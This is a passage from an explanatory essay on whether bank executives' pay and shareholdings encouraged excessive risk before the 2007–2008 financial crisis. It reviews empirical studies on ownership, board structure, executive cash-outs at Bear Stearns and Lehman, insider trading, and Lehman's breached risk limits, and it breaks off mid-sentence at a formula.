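An executive's willingness to gamble also depends on the odds and the size of the possible gains and losses. Suppose that, instead of a coin toss, the bank has a 98% chance of raising its assets from 100 to 101 and a 2% chance of ending up with 40. On average, the assets fall to 99.78. But a 1% gain on the assets is a 20% gain for the shareholders, so their equity rises on average from 5 to 5.88, while the lenders lose an average of 1.1. An executive with logarithmic utility would accept this gamble even with 95% of his or her wealth in the bank. One with a risk aversion of 3 would accept it if his or her other wealth exceeded about two fifths of the stake in the bank. Concentrated wealth therefore strongly discourages executives from taking a gamble that is as likely to fail as to succeed,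 but it discourages them much less from pursuing steady profits with a small chance of disaster, even when they know the odds.

### Banks with powerful owners

If shares reward risk in this way, banks should take more of it where shareholders have more influence over managers. Saunders, Strock and Travlos (1990), in *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking*, compared American banks controlled by stockholders with those controlled by managers. The stockholder-controlled banks took significantly more risk in 1979–82, when relative deregulation gave banks more freedom to act on their incentives.

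Laeven and Levine asked the same question across 48 countries. They took up to ten of the largest listed banks in each and recorded the largest owner's share of the bank's cash flow in 2001, counting it as zero if nobody held at least 10% of the votes. They measured risk mainly by a "z-score," available for 288 banks:

*z* = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

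A bank's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which returns would have to fall below their usual level to use up its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank. Where the largest owner's share was 28 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the logarithm of the z-score was 0.42 lower, so the score was about a third lower. Comparing banks only with others in the same country cut the estimate by about half and left it just short of significance at the 5% level.

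The findings on deposit insurance fit the option argument closely. At a bank whose largest owner had half the cash-flow rights, risk was about one standard deviation higher in countries with deposit insurance than in those without. At banks with no large owner, insurance made no significant difference. The guarantee seems to have raised risk only where an owner had enough power and enough to gain. The ten largest American banks in the sample were all widely held, so this result applies less to them.

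Laeven and Levine also tested whether very large stakes make owners more cautious. They checked whether the link between ownership and risk weakened or reversed when the owner's share was high, and whether banks differed when the founder or a descendant was still on the board. Neither test changed the results. But they had no data on the owners' other wealth, so they couldn't tell whether a large share of a bank was also a large share of its owner's fortune.

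The z-score can make a bank exposed to a rare disaster look safe, because it relies on how much profits varied in the past, and such a bank can have very steady profits until the disaster comes. The crisis exposed this weakness. Beltratti and Stulz calculated 2006 z-scores for large banks, and the banks that later came through the crisis best had lower scores, which are supposed to indicate more risk, than those that did worst.

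In *Bank Owners or Bank Managers*, Gropp and Köhler (2010) compared profits before and during the crisis at more than 1,100 banks in 25 OECD countries, including many without a stock market listing. Banks with a controlling owner earned more before the crisis, lost more during it and were more likely to need government help. Greater risk would be expected to produce this pattern, which is harder to explain by bad management alone. Profits at majority-owned banks in countries with strong shareholder rights fell about five times as much as profits at widely held banks in countries with weak rights.

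That comparison varies both the owner and the law, so it cannot show how much of the gap was due to each. Laeven and Levine had found that a large owner mattered less where the law protected small shareholders well, presumably because managers there already had to attend to shareholders' wishes. Gropp and Köhler concluded that contracts that align bank managers' interests with shareholders' may not be best for society, even if they suit both groups.

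### Boards that favored shareholders

Shareholders also influence managers through the board. Beltratti and Stulz (2009), in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, studied 98 banks with more than $50 billion of assets each, from 20 countries. They scored the boards on 25 attributes that governance experts regard as good for shareholders, including director independence and committee make-up. They compared the banks' stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged −54%.

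Among banks in the same country, a board score one point higher was associated with a return 5.04 percentage points lower. The worst-performing quarter of the banks had an average score of 13.8, and the best-performing quarter had an average of 10.8. That three-point difference corresponds to about 15 of the 71 percentage points that separated the two groups' returns. The worst performers had been more popular with investors in 2006, when they returned 33%, compared with 8% for the banks that later did best.

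Beltratti and Stulz thought it unlikely that banks with shareholder-friendly boards did worse only because those boards forced managers to admit losses sooner. The same banks also did worse in the month after Lehman failed, when investors should have preferred banks that had already been open about their losses. Among 41 banks with data on write-downs, those with friendlier boards had written off more relative to their assets, which suggests that they had taken larger risks. Beltratti and Stulz treat this last result with caution because the sample is small.

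These results don't establish that anyone knowingly gambled with lenders' money. Beltratti and Stulz believe the boards pushed for risks that markets were rewarding and that turned out unexpectedly badly. Fahlenbrach and Stulz believe much the same of chief executives with large stakes. Risk-shifting and an honest misjudgment on shareholders' behalf would produce the same write-downs, and in either case pressure from shareholders failed to keep the bank safe.

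In slides for a later, 164-bank version of *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, Beltratti and Stulz report that banks with a controlling shareholder had higher z-scores before the crisis and did neither better nor worse during it. This conflicts with the findings of Laeven and Levine and of Gropp and Köhler. The difference may arise because Beltratti and Stulz studied only very large banks, but the link between powerful owners and risk is less settled than the other studies suggest.

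### Chief executives' own stakes

Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú examined executives' own stakes, rather than controlling owners or boards, using the dollar incentives of chief executives at 129 large American financial firms in 2006. They counted a firm as failed if it closed between 2007 and 2010 or if another firm bought it in distress. Nineteen firms failed by this definition, including Bear Stearns, Countrywide and Washington Mutual. Counting failures avoids the problem that stock returns cannot fall below −100%.

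They predicted that a larger dollar incentive would raise the chance of failure more at firms with more debt. They measured leverage against the market value of equity, which gives lower figures than the balance-sheet ratios quoted earlier. Leverage was 4.8 for a firm at the 25th percentile of the sample and 7.0 for one at the 75th. The table compares chief executives at the 25th and 75th percentiles of dollar incentive. In the full sample, those executives stood to gain $90,000 and $1.13 million, respectively, for each 1% rise in the share price.

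| Firms compared | Change in the chance of failure at low leverage | Change at high leverage |
|---|---|---|
| All 129 firms | +5 percentage points | +9 points |
| 115 firms, without investment banks and investment advisers | +1 point | +13 points |
| 79 bank holding companies, with further controls | −1 point | +21 points |

Fifteen percent of the firms failed, so a rise of 9 percentage points is large. The effect of leverage was statistically significant in all three samples and strongest among ordinary banks, so the result does not depend on Bear Stearns and Lehman. The volatility incentive from options again showed no relation to failure. Adding controls for the board, severance pay or pay that resembles debt did not change the pattern. Still, 19 failures are few, and the samples have most of them in common.

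The option argument predicts this pattern, but part of it could have a more benign cause. A larger stake also rewards an executive for risky projects that are good for the firm as a whole, and a bank that takes on more of those projects will also fail more often.

The best evidence that share ownership makes executives cautious comes from the same study. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú repeated the test with "distance to default," an estimate based on share prices of how far a firm's assets exceed its debts. Larger stakes now went with *safer* firms at both levels of leverage in the table. The benefit shrank as leverage rose, but their coefficients imply that it disappeared only at a ratio of about 13, and nine firms in ten were below 9.4. In both tests, debt weakened whatever caution a stake produced, but the results differed on whether a larger stake made the typical bank riskier or safer. Failure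 is the more direct measure of disaster, but the distance-to-default result makes it hard to say that large stakes generally made banks more dangerous.

The effect may also depend on the type of bank. Westman (2014) found that higher ownership by managers was associated with better performance in the crisis at small diversified banks and banks with non-traditional businesses, but with worse performance at traditional banks and large diversified ones.

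Testing the outside-wealth threshold would require knowing what each executive owned apart from the bank. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú included an estimate of chief executives' other wealth, which Dittmann and Maug had constructed from records of past pay. The estimate had no detectable relation to failure, and the link between stakes, leverage and failure remained. But Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú treated other wealth only as a separate influence on failure, so they did not test whether chief executives with little of it ran safer banks than those with as much wealth outside the bank as in it.

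## How much executives had taken out before the collapse

Much of a banker's wealth outside the bank originally came from the bank. Securities filings record this money in detail, because senior executives must report every sale of their company's shares and the company must disclose their bonuses. Researchers can therefore use the filings to test the reach premise, the idea that a disaster would hit wealth the executive has not yet cashed out.

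### Nine years at Bear Stearns and Lehman

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) follows ten executives from 2000 to 2008, the five named in each firm's 2007 pay disclosures. These were the chief executive, the finance chief and the three others with the highest pay. For each executive, the paper adds up cash bonuses, the proceeds of share sales and the value of the remaining stock after the collapse, then subtracts what the executive spent on buying shares or exercising options. It leaves out salaries, which were small by comparison. It compares the total with the value of the executive's holdings at the start of 2000.

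| Millions of January 2009 dollars | Cayne (Bear Stearns) | Other four at Bear Stearns | Fuld (Lehman) | Other four at Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 87.5 | 239.3 | 61.6 | 102.4 |
| Net proceeds of shares and options | 289.1 | 817.2 | 461.2 | 389.3 |
| Stock left after the collapse | 11.7 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total received | 388.3 | 1,074.1 | 522.7 | 491.7 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 360.3 | 437.9 | 300.8 | 300.4 |
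| Difference | +28.0 | +636.1 | +222.0 | +191.3 |

The Bear Stearns team received $1.46 billion in total, compared with initial holdings of $798 million. The Lehman team received $1.01 billion, compared with initial holdings of $601 million. *Bankers had cashed in before the music stopped* (2009), a newspaper article by the same three researchers, put the average at almost $250 million per executive. Shareholders who bought stock in either firm in January 2000 and kept it lost most of their investment.

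Most of the approximations Bebchuk and colleagues used make the executives look worse off than they were. Where a firm had not disclosed someone's bonus for a year, they counted it as zero. They valued the initial holdings of three Lehman executives at the later dates when the firm first disclosed them, when the share price was usually higher. Their valuation of Lehman's options has the opposite effect. They used the profit from exercising the options immediately, and an option with years left to run is worth more than that.

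Both firms made executives wait five years before they could sell an award of shares. But most of these executives had been at their firms for a long time, so each year an old award could be sold while a new one was locked up. Lehman's options could become exercisable much sooner. Those it granted in February 2000 were due to become exercisable after four and a half years, but a third of them did so early each time the share price stayed above a set level ($42.50, $47.50 and $52.50). The price passed all three levels within the year.

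Neither Bear Stearns's nor Lehman's pay rules required executives to return old bonuses when the profits behind them turned into losses. Bear Stearns paid its top executives no bonuses for 2007, but Lehman did, citing, among other reasons, "maintaining the Firm's strong risk controls."

### Cayne's account and Fuld's

The two chief executives fared very differently. James Cayne's surplus of $28 million was only 4% of the Bear Stearns team's surplus, and a gain of less than 8% over nine years on holdings of $360 million. He received the money throughout the period, so his annual return depends on when it arrived. If each year's receipts arrived at the end of the year, he earned about 1.5% a year above inflation, slightly less than an investment paying a steady 2% above inflation.

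Even that total overstates what Cayne made from his shares, because it includes $87.5 million in bonuses for his work. The shares alone brought him about $301 million, including the value left after the collapse. That is almost $60 million less than his holdings were worth in 2000, even though Bear Stearns had kept awarding him stock since then.

Nor did Cayne take all of this money out in time. About $61 million of it came from selling his remaining shares in March 2008, after the collapse, at $10.84 each. By the end of 2007 he had received $316 million, which is less than he started with. His sales were largest in 2003, at $67 million, and had fallen to $12 million in 2006 and $15 million in 2007, when the share price was near its peak. Bebchuk and colleagues emphasize that each team sold more shares in 2000–2007 than it still held in 2008. That is true of the Bear Stearns team but not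 of its chief executive, who sold 2.7 million shares and kept 5.7 million. Three of his colleagues sold 5.4 million and kept 1.1 million. (The fourth had left.)

Richard Fuld did much better out of Lehman. The same calculation gives him a return of between 12% and 13% a year above inflation, and he would have made a substantial gain even without his bonuses. He sold most heavily in 2005 and 2006, receiving $207 million. By 2008 he had sold 12.4 million shares and still held 10.9 million, which lost almost all their value. On the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, he sold almost 3 million of them for about 20 cents each.

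Fuld and Cayne both still had a great deal to lose when the boom ended. Between 2000 and the end of 2006, Fuld received about $464 million before tax from bonuses and share sales. That was roughly half the value of the stake he still held, a ratio between the two break-even points in the previous section's coin-toss example. Cayne received about $300 million, less than 30% of the value of his remaining stake.

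The reach premise therefore held fairly well for Cayne, less well for Fuld, and least well for Cayne's colleagues, who had sold most of their shares. These figures are only a rough guide to each person's wealth outside the firm, because they leave out what the executives had saved before 2000 and what they spent or paid in tax afterwards.

### Fourteen large institutions

*Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2014) extended the analysis to the chief executives of 14 institutions. Nine of these, including Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, were the first to receive government rescue money in October 2008. The other five were Bear Stearns, Lehman, Countrywide, Mellon Financial and AIG. An earlier version of the study, *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2011), gives the accounts firm by firm.

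From 2000 to 2008 these chief executives bought their own banks' shares on the market 73 times, for a total of $36 million, and sold them 2,048 times, for $3.47 billion. Johnson, in *What Did Bank CEOs Know And When Did They Know It?*, took this as a sign that bank chiefs were "more knaves than fools," because people who believed in their banks would have kept the stock or bought more. Readers of his post objected that anyone who receives much of their pay in stock will sell some of it to spread the risk, and that executives in other industries do the same.

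The readers' objection was reasonable, since chief executives seldom need to buy shares on the market. They get them as pay or by exercising options. The 14 chiefs spent $1.66 billion exercising options, and if that is counted as buying, they sold only about twice as much as they bought. The number of sales is even less informative. In 2007, Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide filed more than 30 separate reports of exercising exactly 70,000 options and selling the same number of shares. Bhagat and Bolton acknowledge that executives sell to diversify and to raise cash, but consider this only a partial explanation.

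They also calculated a net payoff for the whole group:

- $1,771 million from selling shares, after the cost of purchases and option exercises
- plus $891 million in salaries and bonuses
- minus $2,014 million, the fall in the value of the chief executives' shares during 2008

Executives at the 14 firms had a combined net gain of $649 million. Those at ten of the firms gained money, and the results ranged from a loss of $311 million at Lehman to a gain of $377 million at Countrywide.

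This total depends heavily on the starting year. It drops to $52 million if the count starts in 2002 and to −$412 million if it starts in 2004, though the 2004 figure would be positive without Lehman. The later starting years arguably fit the question better because they exclude sales executives made before most of the mortgage boom, but they also leave less time for gains to build up.

Another weakness is that each account covers an office rather than a person. Merrill Lynch replaced Stan O'Neal late in 2007. Its account includes the money O'Neal made from selling shares but subtracts his successor's $20 million loss in 2008. It omits the fall during 2007 in the value of O'Neal's own stake, which had been the third largest in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample at the end of 2006.

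Whether Cayne gained or lost money at Bear Stearns depends on how many shares he held. Bhagat and Bolton's figures show a gain of $1.9 million and imply that he held about 4.1 million shares, but Bebchuk and colleagues found 5.6 million in his March 2008 filing. With the larger number, the calculation would show a loss of more than $100 million.

Bhagat and Bolton's comparison with smaller banks is more informative. It covers 49 lenders that took rescue money some months after the giants and 37 that took none.

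| Median chief executive | 14 large institutions | 49 later recipients | 37 without rescue money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales since 2000, as a share of holdings in 2000 | 59.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| Net sales since 2004, as a share of holdings in 2004 | 11.8% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Net payoff, 2000–2008 | $19.5 million | $5.2 million | $5.7 million |

Relative to their initial holdings, heads of the largest institutions sold far more stock than heads of the 37 smaller banks, whose shareholders also earned better returns. The difference in sales is the study's best evidence that the selling was unusual, but it also has an innocent explanation. A chief executive who receives large new stock awards every year can sell a lot without reducing the original holding, and large firms may have made larger awards.

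The last row of the table shows that the typical chief executive came out ahead in all three groups, including at banks that took no rescue money, so a positive payoff is weak evidence of reckless incentives. Nine years of salary and bonuses usually outweighed one year's loss on shares.

To link the selling with risk, Bhagat and Bolton compared the three groups on three measures:

- The z-score, which Laeven and Levine also used. It was significantly lower at the 14 large institutions than at the 37 banks without rescue money, which indicates more risk.
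- Write-downs, the losses that banks recorded on their assets. As a share of total assets, they were significantly larger at the 14.
- Emergency borrowing from the Federal Reserve. The 14 borrowed more than either of the other groups, even relative to their size.

The later recipients of rescue money also had lower z-scores and larger write-downs than the 37 banks.

All three measures agree, but they are less independent than they look. Write-downs and emergency loans measure how much trouble a bank got into, not how much risk it chose. The groups depend on which banks took rescue money, so larger losses among the rescued banks are unsurprising. The comparison also can't separate the effect of selling shares from the effects of other differences between Citigroup and a regional lender.

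Bhagat and Bolton seem to have become more careful about claiming that pay incentives caused excessive risk-taking. Their 2011 paper concludes that the incentives "led to" it, while the summary of the 2014 article says that the two "are correlated." In *UNH Study*, a University of New Hampshire press release, they also said that several causes of the crisis were more important than pay.

### Three totals for the same fortune

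Bebchuk and colleagues and Bhagat and Bolton believe that executives' pay gave them reason to take excessive risks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz believe that bank chiefs were caught out by risks they had thought good for shareholders. Yet most of the facts on which the two sides rely are compatible, as the accounts of Cayne and Fuld illustrate:

| Method, in millions of dollars | Cayne | Fuld |
|---|---|---|
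| Fall in the value of the last shareholding since the peak in early 2007 | −902 | −931 |
| Cash received and stock left over, minus holdings in 2000 (Bebchuk and colleagues) | +28 | +222 |
| Cash received, minus the fall in share value during 2008 (Bhagat and Bolton) | +2 | −311 |

The last two methods produce similar estimates of the cash Fuld took out, $523 million and $485 million, but subtract different amounts from it. Bebchuk and colleagues subtract the $301 million he had in Lehman in 2000. Bhagat and Bolton subtract the $796 million they estimate he lost in 2008, most of which was wealth he had gained since 2000 through new awards and a rising share price. Whether Fuld lost money at Lehman depends on whether giving up those gains counts as a loss.

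The fall from the peak measures how much an executive still had at risk when the trouble began, while the total since 2000 shows whether the executive made money overall from those years at the firm. A person can lose $900 million and still be very rich, so a large fall from the peak is compatible with a large gain since 2000.

The studies also cover different years and different banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that bank chiefs sold little in the two years after the end of 2006, but most of the sales that Bebchuk and colleagues recorded took place before that. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample also consists mainly of much smaller firms. Bhagat and Bolton's own figures agree with theirs for such firms, since the median chief executive at a bank without rescue money had sold almost nothing, on balance, since 2004.

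In the 2012 debate, Stulz used Fuld as his example. He estimated that Fuld sold about $470 million of shares and options between 2000 and 2006 and kept about $950 million. Stulz thought it unremarkable for an executive to sell a third of his wealth to diversify. By number of shares, however, Fuld sold more than half. The fractions differ partly because he sold many of his shares earlier, at lower prices, and partly because some came from options he had paid to exercise.

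Stulz then asked why Fuld would have chosen to keep $950 million in Lehman if he had known that he was taking excessive risks. Fuld may have been free to sell only part of that stake. Bebchuk and colleagues report that at least 4.6 million of his 10.9 million shares had vested by January 2008. But 4.6 million shares were worth $395 million at the peak, and someone who expected Lehman to fail would have sold them.

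### Whether cashing out made risk attractive

Bhagat and Bolton give an example of how selling stock can reward a chief executive for a bad strategy. Each year the strategy has a five-in-six chance of earning $500 million and a one-in-six chance of losing $5 billion, an average loss of about $417 million a year. The chief executive knows this, but investors think the worst possible loss is $1 billion, which would make the average a gain of $250 million a year, so the share price rises when the bank adopts the strategy. After a good year, the chief executive sells $200 million of stock at the inflated price. The strategy has a 58% chance of going three years without a loss, and the chief executive can sell more stock after each good year.

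Shareholders who buy or keep the stock are among the losers here, whereas in the previous section's option argument shareholders gained at the lenders' expense. The scheme would work even at a bank with no debt. Owning more shares doesn't solve the problem if the executive can sell them soon enough.

The example depends on the executive knowing something that investors do not. Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that if share prices properly reflect a bank's long-term prospects, damage to those prospects lowers the price at once. A bad decision would then hurt an executive who plans to sell next year, just as it would hurt one who plans to hold for ten years. Bhagat and Bolton accept the logic but think executives control enough of the information to keep investors uninformed. Figures on share sales alone cannot settle this, because an executive who shared the investors' optimism might have sold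 just as many shares to diversify.

A positive total for 2000–2008 also does not show that executives made more by taking risks than they would have by being cautious. Bebchuk and colleagues say that the executives would have made much more if their firms had survived. Suppose a more cautious Lehman had paid Fuld half as much cash but stayed in business. He would have ended up equally rich if his 10.9 million shares had been worth $24 each, less than a third of their peak price. If Cayne had received half of the cash he took out before 2008, he would have needed a share price of about $41, less than a quarter of the peak. In hindsight, both men would probably have been richer if their firms had been more cautious.

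Executives had to decide without hindsight, when collapse probably seemed a remote possibility. If they thought the risky course would add hundreds of millions to their stakes in most cases and ruin the firm in a few, the cash they had already taken out made that risk of ruin easier to accept. How much easier depends on how likely they thought each outcome was and how much they disliked risk, neither of which the filings record.

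Bebchuk and colleagues agree that executives who still held so many shares in 2007 did not expect their firms to collapse soon. They argue that regular bonuses and share sales gave executives a reason to raise short-term results even if that made a large loss more likely at some uncertain later date. They say explicitly that they have shown an incentive but not that anyone acted on it. Executives who saw no danger would have taken the same risks with or without that incentive.

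## Whether executives saw the danger

The belief premise requires that executives saw the danger, but records of bonuses and share sales do not show whether they did. A person can fail to see a danger in several ways, some less innocent than others, so it is too crude to ask, as commentators often did, whether bank chiefs were knaves or fools.

### Four states of mind

- **Ignorance.** The executive does not know that the risk exists.
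- **Overconfidence.** The executive knows that losses are possible but underrates their chance or size.
- **Avoidance.** The executive suspects that an inquiry would bring bad news and does not make it, because the knowledge would be costly to have.
- **Acceptance.** The executive has a fair idea of the odds and goes ahead.

Each leads to different behavior, both at work and with the executive's own money:

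| State of mind | Own investments | Conduct at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Much like those of similar people in other jobs | Takes the risk, and cuts it when a warning arrives |
| Overconfidence | More exposed than those of similar people | Expands faster than rivals and discounts warnings |
| Avoidance | Much like ignorance, perhaps with some uneasy selling | Leaves awkward tests undone and keeps risk officers weak |
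| Acceptance | Sells if the odds look bad for the owner, otherwise holds | Reads the warnings and carries on |

Private investments are useful evidence of what people believed because nobody receives a bonus for making them. A trader who buys bad mortgages for the bank may only be doing what the job rewards, but one who also buys an expensive house probably expects house prices to hold up. This evidence works well for identifying people who expected a crash, but poorly for distinguishing people who avoided learning of the danger from those who never had the chance, because both invest in much the same way.

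### What mortgage professionals did with their own homes

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used property records to study people who worked in securitization, the business of turning pools of loans into securities. They took 400 people from the register of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors who traded and priced mortgage securities. The study compared them with 400 stock analysts who worked for similar firms but did not cover homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not practice real estate law.

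Anyone who saw the crash coming should have sold property in 2004–2006, or at least not bought more. The securitization managers did neither. The gap was widest in 2005:

| Transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

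In 2005, after adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did (significant at the 1% level). They did not differ significantly from the lawyers. The managers also bought more than the analysts in 2004 and 2006, but chance could explain those gaps. The gap in 2002 was almost as large as in 2005, so the boom alone does not explain why the managers bought more.

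The managers also did badly when they bought and sold homes. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's results with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000. By the end of 2010, the managers had done 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts on this measure. Among the managers, the 161 at firms that issued mortgage securities did 6 points worse than the 239 at firms that invested in them. This counts against the view that Wall Street knowingly sold bad securities to ignorant customers, because the sellers should then have been the first to get out of housing.

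The average income on the managers' mortgage applications rose from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006, which could explain why they bought houses. But the analysts' incomes rose too, and the managers were no more cautious than the other groups about how much they spent on a house relative to their income. They also did not try to leave the risk with their lenders. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as the other groups did, and showed no special preference for states where lenders cannot pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets.

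The study covers middle managers, not chief executives, and it can't rule out that some of them bet against housing in other ways. It also concerns house prices in general. A manager could have known the loans in a particular security were terrible and still have thought a second home in a good suburb was a fine investment. The results do rule out a widespread expectation of a housing crash among the people who priced mortgages for a living. Some others near the market were warier or luckier. An early draft (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did.

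### Three studies of insiders' trades

For senior executives, the closest equivalent is trading in their own bank's shares. Here the evidence conflicts.

Adebambo, Brockman and Yan (2015), in *Anticipating the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, compared stock trades by managers of American financial firms with those by managers of other listed companies, excluding trades connected with options. In each of the six half-years from 2006 to 2008, managers of financial firms bought more of their own firm's stock, or sold less, relative to the firm's value, than the other managers did. The difference was significant in four half-years. From the second half of 2007, as prices fell, managers of financial firms bought more than they sold. Stock analysts rated financial firms lower than other firms in every month of those three years, though much of the further decline in the financial firms' ratings came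 after the crisis had begun. Adebambo and colleagues concluded that flawed judgment contributed more to the crisis than flawed incentives did.

However, the comparison treats the financial sector as one group. If managers at a few heavily exposed lenders were selling shares while those at hundreds of sound banks and insurers were buying, the average would still suggest that managers were confident.

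Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, compared insiders at banks with high and low exposure to housing. The two groups traded alike before 2006. From the middle of that year, when house prices first fell, insiders at high-exposure banks were 20% more likely to sell, and the pattern was stronger among chief executives. Insiders' trades in 2006 also predicted how their banks' shares would perform in the crisis. An investor who picked bank stocks based on those trades would have earned a risk-adjusted return of more than 40%.

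A working-paper version, *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis* (Cziraki, 2011), covers 100 banks and uses their share returns in the crisis as a proxy for exposure, so it may count some banks as exposed that were merely unlucky. In 2006, chief executives in the worst-performing third sold about 9 percentage points more of their holdings than those in the best-performing third. They normally sold about 4% a year. A chief executive who sold 13% of a stake in 2006 may have been worried, but still kept 87% of it.

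Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016), in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, examined earlier sales, from January 2005 to March 2006, before house prices turned. They reasoned that insiders who expect a crash stop selling as it approaches for fear of prosecution. A one-standard-deviation increase in sales by a bank's top five executives was associated with a return 7.3 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008, and 13.3 points lower at banks with above-average exposure to real estate. Sales by independent directors and lower-ranking officers had no significant relation to returns, as one would expect if only the top executives knew enough to worry.

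If Cziraki is right about the dates, executives learned of the danger from public news about house prices and were quicker than investors to see what it meant for their own bank. If Peydró and colleagues are right, some top executives had doubts while their banks were still adding to their mortgage holdings. The studies may disagree partly because they cover different people and months. Cziraki found no difference in 2004 and 2005 for insiders as a group, whereas Peydró and colleagues found the earlier selling only among the top five executives and also included the first quarter of 2006. Neither study contradicts Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding that chief executives sold little in 2007 and 2008, because the suspicious sales came before that.

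Both studies that distinguish between banks found informative selling at the riskier ones, so executives there probably had some sense of the danger. But the amounts they sold suggest that they were uneasy about their banks and did not expect them to fail.

### Chief executives who held on to their options

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *CEO Overconfidence & Financial Crisis*, tried to identify overconfidence directly among chief executives of listed American banks from 1994 to 2009. They counted an executive as overconfident after he or she put off exercising options more than 100% "in the money," provided this happened at least twice. For an option with an exercise price of $30, that means keeping it when the shares are above $60. An executive who wanted to diversify would take such a profit, so keeping the option suggests great faith in the bank.

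In *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis*, Lin (2016), one of the four researchers, summarizes the main differences. The crisis years are 1998, when Russia's default shook American banks, and 2007–2009.

| | Banks with overconfident chief executives | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in loans, outside crises | 15.0% | 10.4% |
| Yearly growth in real estate loans, outside crises | 18.1% | 6.6% |
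| Changed chief executive in crisis years | 25.9% | 15.8% |
| Failed in crisis years | 10.4% | 4.2% |

Outside crises, leverage also grew 5.4 percentage points a year faster at banks with overconfident chief executives. Many of the loans these banks made in good years later defaulted. Banks with overconfident chief executives in 1997 lost heavily in 1998. Those losses should have corrected simple ignorance of the danger, but the same banks tended to have overconfident chief executives again before 2007.

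The measure does not isolate overconfidence, because an executive might also keep valuable options out of a taste for risk. Options get that far into the money only after the share price has doubled, so the heads of booming banks are the most likely to be labelled overconfident. An executive who keeps the options also has more money riding on the share price than one who exercises them and sells the shares. The "overconfident" chief executives therefore had different incentives from the others, and presumably different beliefs too.

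### Lehman's risk limits

Lehman's senior management and board received written reports that the firm was taking more risk than its own limits allowed, according to Anton Valukas's testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010). Valukas said that the firm's risk models had accurately shown the breaches. The bankruptcy court had appointed him, a lawyer, to find out why Lehman failed, and his team interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed about 35 million pages of documents.

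The most important limit was on what Lehman called its risk appetite, the amount it could lose and still make a minimum profit. Lehman measured its risk against this limit every day. It had told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, that the limit was a "binding constraint on its risk-taking." In practice, management raised the limit when it got in the way:

- In late 2006, management decided to disregard a separate limit on the size of single deals, because it had cost the firm profitable business. By July 2007, Lehman had committed itself to about 30 deals that exceeded it.
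- In May 2007, Lehman agreed to its largest investment, in the property company Archstone. It was clear beforehand that the deal would break the risk appetite limit. Management went ahead and raised the limit.
- By October 2007, Lehman was more than 20% above the new, higher limit. It ended the breach at the end of the year by raising the limit again.

The regulator knew about the breaches and did nothing to stop them. Meanwhile, Lehman's less liquid assets, which it could not sell quickly, rose from $86.9 billion at the end of 2006 to $174.6 billion in early 2008, according to a passage of the examiner's report quoted by Financial Training Partners.

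Lehman's risk department had little power to enforce its objections. In 2006 and 2007 it reported to the head of a business line, although the rules called for it to be independent. Management overruled or disregarded its view in several cases, including Archstone. In the summer of 2007, some executives began to worry about whether Lehman could fund its commitments. One of them, Ian Lowitt, observed that this was why a firm has limits: "Markets do seize up." In 2008, the Treasury secretary and the president of the New York Fed repeatedly pressed Fuld to raise capital or find a partner, and the Treasury secretary grew frustrated at how slowly Fuld moved.

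So Lehman's leaders knew about the risk in the ordinary sense. Valukas thought they had consciously exceeded the limits because they "believed, erroneously," that the deals would be profitable, and he found no grounds for legal claims over those decisions. They may have been overconfident, or they may have accepted a gamble they thought worth taking. It is unclear from the record which is true, because a limit shows that a risk is large but not how likely the loss is.

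There are also signs that some executives avoided learning about the danger. Lehman ran stress tests, which estimate a firm's losses in a bad market, but left out many of its riskiest assets, including commercial real estate. The tests it shared with the regulator showed losses of less than $4 billion. When staff experimentally included the missing assets in 2008, one test showed a loss of $9.4 billion and another $13.4 billion. Valukas said that the official tests gave false comfort and deprived management and the board of information that might have led them to act sooner. One would expect people who preferred not to hear bad news to leave out the assets most likely to produce it, but a firm could also leave them out because they are hard to value.

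Other banks gave their risk officers more authority. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk departments were. Those with higher scores in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities without government-sponsored backing. The link between strong risk departments and lower risk remained after they controlled for how closely the chief executive's pay followed the share price. In the published version, they also found that high-scoring banks had fewer bad loans and better stock returns in the crisis.

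Cautious banks may be more likely to hire strong risk officers, although Ellul and Yerramilli got the same result when they compared each bank with itself over time. Either way, some banks could see enough in 2006 to avoid the worst securities. Lehman also had good models, but nobody there could make its leaders act on them.

### What a lost fortune proves

Stulz asks why Fuld kept $950 million in Lehman. The question relies on the appealing inference that an executive who lost a fortune must have been mistaken, so bad incentives cannot have been the problem.

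How much does holding on reveal? Suppose that each year the bank's shares either return *g* more than a safe investment or, with probability *p*, become worthless. An executive who scores outcomes by the logarithm of wealth, as in the earlier examples, chooses the fraction *f* of that wealth to keep in the bank so as to maximize

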